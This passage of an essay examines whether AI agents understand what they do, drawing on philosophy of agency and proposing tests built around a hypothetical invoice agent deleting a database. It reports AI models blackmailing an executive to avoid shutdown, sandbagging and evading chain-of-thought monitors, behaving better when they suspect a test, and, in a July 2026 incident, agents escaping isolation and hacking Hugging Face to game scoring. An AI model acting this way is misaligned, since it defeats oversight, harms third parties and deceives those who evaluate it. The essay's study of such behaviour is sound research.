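Bender and Koller also limited their claim to training on form alone and allowed that other kinds of data might supply meaning. Many current models also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code. When the invoice agent runs a command, the database returns an error or a count of deleted rows. That message is also text, but it comes from the database itself rather than from someone writing about databases. The agent therefore has some limited contact with what its words refer to, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks.

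So the octopus example is now a much weaker argument about what today's agents could ever learn. It still describes a failure that agents are prone to. The PocketOS agent, for example, wrote fluently about deletions but, by its own account, had only guessed what it was deleting.

### Treating a system as an agent

Daniel Dennett thought that people who look for a hidden ingredient of understanding misunderstand what it means to credit someone with beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone playing a chess computer could in principle trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance). She could also study its program (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win and can see the board, and so predict that it will take her undefended queen (the intentional stance). On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour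 the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

One objection is that, on this view, too many things count as having beliefs. For example, one can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. Dennett accepted that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree.

List sets a higher bar, treating a system as an intentional agent only if doing so is indispensable for explaining what it does. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation is just as good. He thinks a simple chess computer fails too, because a rule that maps each board position to the next describes it completely. Explanations of people's behavior in terms of neurons usually cannot replace explanations in terms of what they believe and want. If an AI system is too complex to explain without referring to its goals and beliefs,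 List thinks it should count as an agent for the same reason.

His test is part of an account of free will, which he thinks requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions. An agent has control when its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. In the invoice case, one would ask whether the agent would have left the customer database alone if it had not represented the database as the source of the error. One would also ask whether, given that representation, it would still have deleted the database if circumstances had been slightly different, such as if the request had been reworded. If both answers are yes, the representation explains the deletion better than any list of the model's internal numbers would.

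This comes close to defining reason-guided action, but the reason can be a bad one. An agent could pass List's test without recognising that anything is forbidden. List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he says also requires a capacity for moral thought.

A critic might say that whether goals are indispensable to an explanation depends on who is explaining. If engineers learned to trace every step of a model's computation, they might no longer need to mention its goals. It would be strange if the model stopped being an agent because its engineers had learned more. List would answer that a complete account of the small steps leaves out a pattern that exists at a higher level. Somebody who knew the position of every atom in an office could predict that a clerk's hand will reach for the phone. But knowing that she wants to reach a customer helps us see that she would have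 sent an email if the line had been dead, and learning more physics would not help us see this.

Searle would call this a useful way of talking about a machine that has no mind. But his objection matters less here because List's test is meant to determine which explanation works, and an explanation can work whether or not the system experiences anything.

Frank Martela applied a similar test to language-model agents in a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, and concluded that some of them have "functional free will". His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary military drone with abilities like those of existing systems. Voyager's designers told it to discover as many different things as it could. It proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, checks whether the code worked, and saves successful code for later. Martela argues that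 nobody can understand or predict such agents without assuming that they have goals, choose between options and control what they do.

The case for Voyager is reasonable but incomplete. Its design explains why it will propose a task, check the result and try again. But asking what a sensible player would do is a better way to predict *which* task it will propose when it has a stone pickaxe and no food. This supports predictive understanding within the game. It has little bearing on normative understanding, and Martela does not claim that functional free will is enough for moral responsibility.

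### The six capacities of responsible autonomy

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure is much more negative about current AI in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (*Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, 2026). Like List, he treats free will as a matter of how a system controls its behaviour, not as an exception to the laws of physics. But he asks for more than List does, proposing that an agent can properly be given credit and blame only if it has six capacities. He finds current AI deficient in each.

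| Capacity | What it requires | Verschure's objection to current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Simulating situations other than the present one | Training freezes the system's internal representations, and its own experience does not rebuild them |
| Endogenous drive | Acting from needs of one's own | People supply the goals through rewards, fine-tuning and prompts |
| Leeway | Generating alternatives from one's own history and model of the world | The variety comes from random sampling and human training data |
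| Normative self-governance | Inferring norms from others, weighing them and helping to revise them | Training imposes norms, and the system conforms without being able to revise them |
| Diachronic integrity | Holding to commitments over time despite disruption | A longer memory is not a commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Attributing actions and their outcomes to oneself | No closed loop compares intention, action and outcome with a model of the self |

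His conclusion that no current system qualifies is a judgement about how such systems work, not a test result. He describes the audit as diagnostic. The companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), states that no system has yet gone through the full set of tests he proposes.

He calls these tests the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. Researchers start by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. They then interfere with the mechanism that supposedly produces a capacity, and check whether the predicted change occurs inside the system before its behaviour changes. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always obeys a rule. It might do so because it weighs the rule against other priorities, or because a filter blocks certain outputs.

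Suppose two invoice agents never touch the customer database. A software lock blocks the first, while the second weighs the prohibition against the need to clear the error. If researchers weaken whatever gives the prohibition its weight, the second agent should obey it less reliably as the deadline approaches, and the first should behave as before. Researchers need access to the system's internals to run this test properly. If they can only vary the situations the system faces, the result may be "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a fail.

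One objection is that the suite measures agreement with Verschure's own theory. He replies that the six requirements recur throughout the philosophy of free will, and that researchers would look for whatever mechanism a system's designers say it has, not the one he proposes. This answers only part of the objection, because an agent that reliably obeyed prohibitions because it recognised them as such would still fail if it had no needs of its own, and only someone who accepts his theory would think that failure matters.

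The capacities also correspond only loosely to the four senses of understanding. Active decoupling involves something like predictive understanding, but also requires a system to rebuild its representations from its own experience. Normative self-governance requires much more than recognising that an act is forbidden. Verschure explicitly sets aside the question of what experience feels like, although "experiential ownership" sounds like consciousness. A system could therefore fail his tests and still understand its actions in every sense that matters to the invoicing company.

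### Goals set from outside

Other critics also object that AI systems lack drives of their own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within pre-programmed objectives. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the enactive view of the mind, which holds that living things make sense of their surroundings through their own goals and needs. It argues that language models have no standards of success of their own because they depend on outside signals to evaluate what they produce.

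This objection to machine understanding seems too strong. A bookkeeper processes invoices because her employer told her to, and she may still understand the work perfectly. An enactivist can answer that losing her job would matter to her because she has a life of her own, whereas nothing matters to the AI agent. On this view, she can understand what a loss means to a customer because she could suffer losses herself.

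Whether the enactivist is right depends on what "understanding" means. To predict what a deletion will destroy, an agent has to track whether a copy exists, wherever its goal came from. It can also recognise a prohibition without caring about it, just as a spy can know a country's laws well without accepting any of them as her own. The enactivist has a better case if understanding a loss means knowing how it feels, but that is a claim about conscious understanding.

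Reason-guided action is less clear. The agent that leaves the database alone because its instructions forbid the deletion is acting on something it recognised, so it meets the definition. The prohibition guided the agent even if, as a critic could say, the reason belongs to the company that wrote the instructions. That objection would affect who deserves credit for the restraint, and perhaps who deserves blame when it fails.

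"Set from outside" is also ambiguous. Developers choose how to train a model, but they do not specify each of its tendencies, and the result may not be what they wanted. Users choose the task, but the agent often chooses the steps. For example, someone at the invoicing company asked for the error to go away, but nobody asked for the deletion. Evolution and upbringing also give people many goals they did not choose. List notes that judges do not require defendants to have controlled everything that formed their character.

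Verschure would reply that people's goals, wherever they came from, now serve their own survival and needs, whereas an AI system's goals serve somebody else. That is a good reason to deny that the system is autonomous, and Verschure uses it to argue that current AI systems, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, are extensions of human agency. But a system that extends somebody's agency can still predict the effects of its actions, and may do so better than that person.

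### What a regulator can take from these arguments

In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness depends on large-scale rhythmic activity of the kind found in nervous systems. He doubts that current AI agents come close to having it, but says they can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life". A regulator who agrees with him has a reason to doubt that a machine can know what it is like to lose a home, which could support reserving eviction cases for human judges. But his argument gives no reason to assume that an agent cannot foresee harm or hide what it has done.

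Declaring that AI systems are not sentient does not show that they cannot be trusted to follow a prohibition, though they may well be untrustworthy. A legislature could easily make this mistake when drafting a law. Searle's argument does not show this either, because he begins by granting that the machine's answers are as good as a person's. People make the reverse mistake when they take an agent's skill at concealment as a sign that it has feelings.

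The arguments about predictive understanding have more practical consequences. If Bender and Koller's objection applied to agents that act on real systems, a company could not rely on an agent to recognise when to ask for permission, and would need a software lock on every dangerous command. Block's machine gives regulators a reason to reject a short, fixed list of test questions, since a developer could train a model on the answers.

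Autonomy also matters to regulators because, Verschure warns, an agent with needs of its own might resist a shutdown that threatened them. It might also trade any norm it had learned against other things it valued. He therefore wants deployers to build in a stop and certain prohibitions that the agent cannot unlearn, and he proposes separate safety tests for both. On his account, a machine that qualified as a responsible agent would need a stop button more than today's systems do.

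The invoicing company doesn't need to settle the dispute over consciousness. Even if it accepted everything Searle says, it would still have to find out whether its agent can tell a live database from a test copy, and whether the agent will leave the live one alone when instructed to.

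## How to test whether a system knows what it is doing

The invoicing company can learn a lot about what its agent understands, as long as it tests one system and one kind of action at a time. An agent may know exactly what deleting a database does and still be badly wrong about refunds. The company also has to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model, because the new version may behave differently.

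A reasonable sequence has six steps.

1. Decide which sense of understanding matters, and write down which results would count against it.
2. Ask the agent what the action would do.
3. Change one fact and see whether the prediction changes as it should.
4. Change only the permission and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Compare what the agent says with what it does.
6. Look inside the model for the information that supposedly guided it.

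Suppose the company wants to know whether it can stop having an engineer approve every deletion. Besides having predictive understanding, the agent would have to recognise which deletions its instructions forbid and hold back for that reason. The company should write down this standard before it starts testing. Otherwise, someone who wants to drop the approvals can treat every right answer as understanding and every wrong one as a slip.

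### Asking what the action would do

If a new employee says that deleting the customer database would permanently destroy the records, her manager can be fairly confident that she knows what deletion is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people but may fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

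In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half that guessing would have got wrong. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

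These error rates should not be applied to current systems, because all seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Results varied even among these models. In a second test, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether its example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. The study did not give the tasks to people, so Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Their point about exams does not depend on the error rates. A company that gives its agent the data-handling quiz it gives new staff cannot assume that a pass means the same for the agent as for a person.

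A system may also pass a test by repeating memorised answers, such as stock warnings about deletion. Mancoridis and colleagues partly avoided this by taking some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. The invoicing company can do so by testing its system on invented databases.

Testers should also consider who writes the unfamiliar test items. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers wrote theirs themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and so may have unintentionally made them too hard. It recommends using a writer who does not know the hypothesis. A vendor testing its own agent might make the opposite mistake and write items that are too easy.

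### Changing one fact

The agent's estimate of the loss should depend on relevant facts, such as whether a recent copy exists, and not on irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week. An agent that revises its estimate after every change fails the test, just as one that never revises it does.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on these two requirements and showed that a system can predict very well without representing what the tester expected. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict a planet's next position almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law from the orbits, but it got the forces wrong. The researchers looked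 for the formula that best described its answers and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. When they used a comparison program that had the true masses and positions, they found the right law every time.

The same researchers trained networks on the board game Othello, and the networks almost always chose legal moves. But when one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right. It had apparently tracked only as much of the board as it needed for the next move.

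The invoice agent could take a similar shortcut by treating any database with "test" in its name as disposable, which would nearly always be right in most companies. To catch this, the tester can name the live database "test_old" and the rehearsal copy "customers_live", so that only the settings show which is which. The agent will then identify both correctly if it checks the settings and neither if it goes by the names.

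Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit result came from how the network was built. The earlier network received positions as thousands of separate labels and had to learn which labels were close together in space. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training. When their network received the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the planet's ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits. When it received only the last two, it represented the force, as Newton did. The Keplerian network made better predictions.

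A network may have a coherent model even if a tester looks for Newton's law and doesn't find it, because the network may have learned Kepler's instead. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Kepler's model would do worse in situations unlike its training. Similarly, the company's agent can think about deletions differently from an engineer, as long as it still predicts their results correctly in unusual situations.

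Both studies mostly used small networks trained only on orbits or games. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a short version of the force test, and most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the results are weak evidence about those models and even weaker evidence about later ones.

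### Changing only the permission

To test for normative understanding, the company writes 200 versions of the invoice task, with different errors and databases, and runs each version twice. The instructions permit the agent to delete the database causing the error in one run and forbid it in the other. Everything else is the same, including a login that allows the deletion in both runs.

Suppose the agent deletes the database in 180 of the 200 authorised runs (90%) and 30 of the 200 forbidden ones (15%). The difference is 75 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Since only the permission changed, the prohibition guides the agent's behaviour.

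The authorised runs are essential. Imagine a second agent that deletes the database in 30 forbidden runs and 30 authorised ones. The prohibition has no effect on this agent, which just doesn't delete very often. But on an ordinary safety test, which includes only forbidden runs, it would look as obedient as the first agent.

The first agent might still be reacting to something cruder than a prohibition, such as the word "not". The company can check by forbidding the deletion of a different database. The agent should then go back to deleting this one about 180 times. The company can also rewrite the prohibition without negative words, such as "only the finance director may delete this". If the agent still responds to the instruction's meaning after changes like these, it has at least some normative understanding of this kind of action.

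An agent that destroys a forbidden database 15% of the time is still unsafe and needs a software lock. The 30 failures are worth reading one by one. If most of them come from tasks where the prohibition was on page 40 of a manual, the agent probably missed it. If most come from tasks with a tight deadline, the agent may have seen the prohibition but given it too little weight.

### When the prohibition makes little difference

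Now suppose the agent deletes the database in 180 authorised runs and 170 forbidden ones. From the totals alone, this difference of 5 percentage points could be chance. Comparing the paired runs can reveal more. If ten tasks changed from deletion to no deletion when the company added the prohibition, and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided only about once in 500 tries. If 25 changed one way and 15 the other, chance could explain the difference. In either case, the prohibition prevented few deletions.

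The agent may have failed to recognise the prohibition, or recognised it and gone ahead. The totals are the same in either case, so the company needs further evidence to tell which happened.

| Further check | If the agent failed to recognise the prohibition | If it recognised and disregarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the run just before the deletion and ask the copy whether it may delete | It often answers wrongly | It answers correctly |
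| Repeat the prohibition next to the delete command | Deletions fall sharply | Deletions change little |
| Offer an equally quick way to clear the error | The agent takes it about as often in both conditions | It may take it more often when deletion is forbidden |
| Compare the agent's reports to its user | It omits the deletion equally often in both conditions | It may omit the deletion more often when it was forbidden |
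| Examine the model's internal activity | Nothing marks the deletion as forbidden | Something marks it as forbidden before the agent acts |

If 190 of the 200 copied runs give the right answer, and repeating the prohibition reduces deletions only from 170 to 160, that would suggest the agent disregarded the prohibition. If most of the copies answer wrongly, and repeating the prohibition reduces deletions from 170 to 25, the agent probably overlooked it. Real results will often be less clear, and an agent may overlook the rule in some tasks and disregard it in others.

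No single check is conclusive. A question can remind the agent of a rule it was not considering, just as a colleague's question about someone's afternoon may remind her of a forgotten meeting. Repeating the prohibition might also make it seem more important, so violations could fall sharply even if the agent had seen it the first time and given it little weight.

Agents leave a lot out of their reports anyway, so an agent's failure to mention a deletion is, on its own, poor evidence that it is hiding one. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how well questions about a task could be answered from the full record of the work and from the agent's own report. Across 37 tasks, the reports scored 40.7 percentage points lower. The company should check whether agents omit deletions more often when deletion is forbidden.

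### Models that name the problem and proceed

The best-known laboratory evidence of disregard comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. In one scenario, a model that managed a company's email discovered that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models Anthropic tested, from several developers, threatened to expose him. In Anthropic's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the models showed "sophisticated awareness of ethical constraints" and violated them anyway. Some acted this way despite direct instructions not to.

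This is stronger evidence than a confession, because the models wrote about the ethical problem before they acted. An agent that writes "this is blackmail, but it is my best option" and then sends the email has correctly identified the act before committing it. It appears to have understood that the act was wrong, but that understanding did not guide what it did.

However, the scenario strongly suggested blackmail. It placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together in a short set of emails, and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged both points. A model trained on fiction may recognise a plot in which the affair has to matter and continue the story. Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "deliberate strategic reasoning" is also an interpretation of what the models wrote. The company could test whether the models were continuing a story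 by adding an easy, legitimate way to avoid the shutdown, or by placing the affair among hundreds of dull emails.

The benchmark by Li, Fung and colleagues showed that newer models differ too much to call this a general failing of current systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within what it is authorised to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

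### What a chain of thought can show

A chain of thought can leave out what influenced the model, so it is imperfect evidence for the fifth step, even though it seems to record why the agent acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

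If the invoice agent writes that its instructions forbid the deletion and then deletes the database, the company has good reason to think that the agent recognised the prohibition. But the agent may also recognise the prohibition without writing it down, so the company learns very little if the agent never mentions it.

Even if the agent's chain of thought mentions the prohibition, that sentence may not have affected what the agent did. If the company can edit the chain of thought, it can test this by removing the sentence, letting the model continue from there, and comparing the results over many runs. If the agent behaves the same way with and without the sentence, the sentence probably did not guide it, though the prohibition might still have done so by some other route.

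Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations without being caught, it succeeded. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's official safety report as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought.

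OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code inside ordinary text, so it thinks the risk may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. But ability still matters to someone testing the invoice agent. If a model can leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that there was no such reasoning. For the same reason, if the flags in the coding simulation depended on reading chains of thought, part of the improvement could come from the model writing down less of its reasoning.

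Researchers expected some of this. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts in Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

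### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine every step of the sequence. The clearest figures come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information. Across 26 types of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

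These figures suggest that the models learned to be guided by the rules, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests. The models' chains of thought often mentioned that they were being tested. When the researchers altered the chains of thought so that a model no longer noticed the test, covert actions became more common, and when they made it more aware of the test, covert actions became rarer.

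Anthropic found a similar pattern in its blackmail scenario when it asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. This comparison is weaker than the Apollo one because Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else in a run could have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail.

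If the agents suspected they were being tested, this could have changed the invoice results in either direction. The agent that deleted the database in only 30 of the runs where deletion was forbidden might do so more often when it believes nobody is checking. The agent that deleted it in 170 might have concluded that the database was fake and that deleting it would harm nobody. In that case, it would not have overlooked the rule or disregarded it in the ordinary sense, and it could behave much better with real customers than the test suggests.

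The company can reduce the problem by replaying real tasks from its records in a copy of its systems, and by leaving out obvious bait. It can also show the transcripts to a separate copy of the model, ask which ones look like tests, and compare the deletion rates in those transcripts with the rates in the rest. This works only if the model says what it suspects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that it measures only what the model writes. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

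### Asking the model about its own state

If a model could report accurately on its own internal activity, the company could ask the agent what it had noticed. Anthropic tested this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in 2025. The researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and inserted it while the model was doing something else. They told the model that they might have inserted a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. In the control trials, they inserted nothing.

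The models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, did so in about a fifth of trials. It often reported the insertion before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it wasn't just reading its own output. This is evidence of a real but unreliable ability. The researchers warn that some details in its reports, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

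A prompt can also lead a model to report something that did not happen. In later work at Anthropic, researchers injected no thought but started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected one. The word the model was then most likely to produce was "elephant". Control trials guard against this kind of error. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that only half the trials contain an injected thought, so a model that always says yes will be wrong half the time. If the invoicing company asks the agent "Did you notice that this was forbidden?", it should ask the same question after the authorised runs, as a control, and count how often the agent says yes.

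### Looking inside the model

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), offers a way to check whether a model recognizes what it is doing without asking it. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. With this tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, they can stop the model at any point and list the words it is closest to saying, including words it never goes on to say.

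For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

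The swap is good evidence that the model was using the information, because changing the information changed the answer. A readout alone would show only that the information was present. The swap works like changing only the permission, except that the change is made inside the model.

Another of their experiments shows why the difference matters. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. So even if the lens shows "forbidden" just before the invoice agent deletes the database, the agent's choice might not depend on it.

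Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed that asking a model a question can change what is in the model. When the model had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the numbers appeared. So if a copy of the invoice agent correctly says it may not delete the database, that shows the copy can retrieve the rule, but not that the rule was available in the same form when the original agent acted.

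The lens could help show whether the agent that deleted the database in 170 forbidden runs failed to recognise the prohibition or disregarded it. If "forbidden" is missing from the lens before most of the deletions, and the agent stops deleting when the researchers insert it, that would suggest a failure to recognise the prohibition. If the word is already there and strengthening it changes nothing, disregard is more likely. The researchers should make the same checks in authorised runs whose instructions also contain the word, for example "deletion is no longer forbidden", because the lens might just be picking up the vocabulary of the instructions.

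The tool has also produced some evidence that reasons can guide a model's actions. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and when the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. The principles were apparently affecting what the model did, since removing them should have left its good habits intact if the training had merely attached labels to those habits.

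The lens can also reveal when a model suspects it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour not otherwise seen. Applying the lens to the agent that deleted the database in only 30 of the runs where deletion was forbidden would check for this suspicion more directly than asking the agent whether it thought the task was real.

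The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers describe its results as approximate and incomplete. If "forbidden" does not appear, the model may still represent the prohibition in another form. Anthropic developed the method on its own models and has since released newer models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful outside check but far from a full replication.

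None of this settles whether a model has conscious understanding. The researchers borrow the idea of a "global workspace" from a theory of how information becomes available for reasoning and speech in the human brain, but they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary they wrote after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. Hugging Face's article concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

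Most companies cannot run the sixth step themselves, because they use a model through an online service that doesn't show them its internal activity. The invoicing company could ask the developer to run the test, or use a model whose weights are public. If it can do neither, it can still run the first five steps, but it should keep requiring the engineer's approval for deletions if the results don't show whether the agent missed the prohibition or ignored it.

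## What the agents knew in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The invoicing company can rerun its tests until it knows whether its agent missed a prohibition or ignored it, but investigators of a real incident have only the records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were looking for clues about how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat and still pass.

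OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase, over 90% joined quickly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

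The investigators conclude that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. This conclusion mainly concerns normative understanding. The records also contain evidence about what the agents predicted and what guided their choices. The evidence is stronger for some senses of understanding than for others.

### Predicting what would happen

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test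 did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they generated and passed.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. This mistake is limited evidence against predictive understanding, because the agents still acted on what they expected the obstacle to do, as a burglar does when he cuts the wire to a dummy alarm. Their behaviour fitted their false belief in some detail. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its own flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript, and they sometimes warned new agents not to look at theirs.

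The agents also revised some predictions when they got new evidence. On 9 July, an agent reported that its software environment had crashed and reset. Others hoped that a forced reset would let them swap their targets for easier ones, and one agent volunteered to try. It never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the experiment. The agents had suspected that memory errors caused the resets, and dropped the idea when resets also happened on machines that weren't using much memory. But one agent announced, on very little evidence, that resets came at regular intervals, and others soon showed that it was wrong.

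Most of these predictions concern the agents' own tasks. There is less evidence that the agents thought about the effects on Hugging Face. In the best example, an agent obtained a key to some of the company's cloud machines, recognised that the key would let it restart or delete machines that were in use, and decided not to. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is mostly about what a break-in might reveal, and seldom about whom it might harm.

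### Recognising that the attack was forbidden

OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and said that it would fail if it did anything else. Several agents wrote that the attack went beyond these instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

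However, an agent that calls an approach out of scope may only be predicting that the approach won't earn a pass, which doesn't require normative understanding. The instructions combined the restriction with a warning about failing, so many of the agents' remarks could reflect either such a prediction or normative understanding. For example, one agent noted that its approach might produce the correct flag but would not use the required flaw.

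Other remarks do not seem to be about scores. OpenAI quotes one agent that described the group as attacking a third party with a leaked token, and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another agent had gained access to an email account through a machine it had taken over, and considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), so it asked on the message board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email and the first did not send it, although the scorer they imagined would not have assessed emails.

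The agents used stolen credentials to take over a company's servers, so it is odd that they objected to sending one polite email. Perhaps breaking into software seemed close enough to the assigned task, while writing to a stranger did not. Either way, their grasp of what they were allowed to do was uneven, and anyone who had tested them only on the email would have greatly overestimated it.

It is also unclear how many of the 700 agents recognised that the attack was forbidden. The investigators' evidence comes from AI classifiers that searched only 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators chose these at random early in the investigation, when they had only a set that OpenAI had selected. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen agents thought the attack was permitted, about a tenth of the whole group could still have thought so. With a sample of 10, about a quarter could have. The evidence supports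 the claim that many agents knew they were breaking the rules, but not that all of them did.

### Refusing, pausing and joining anyway

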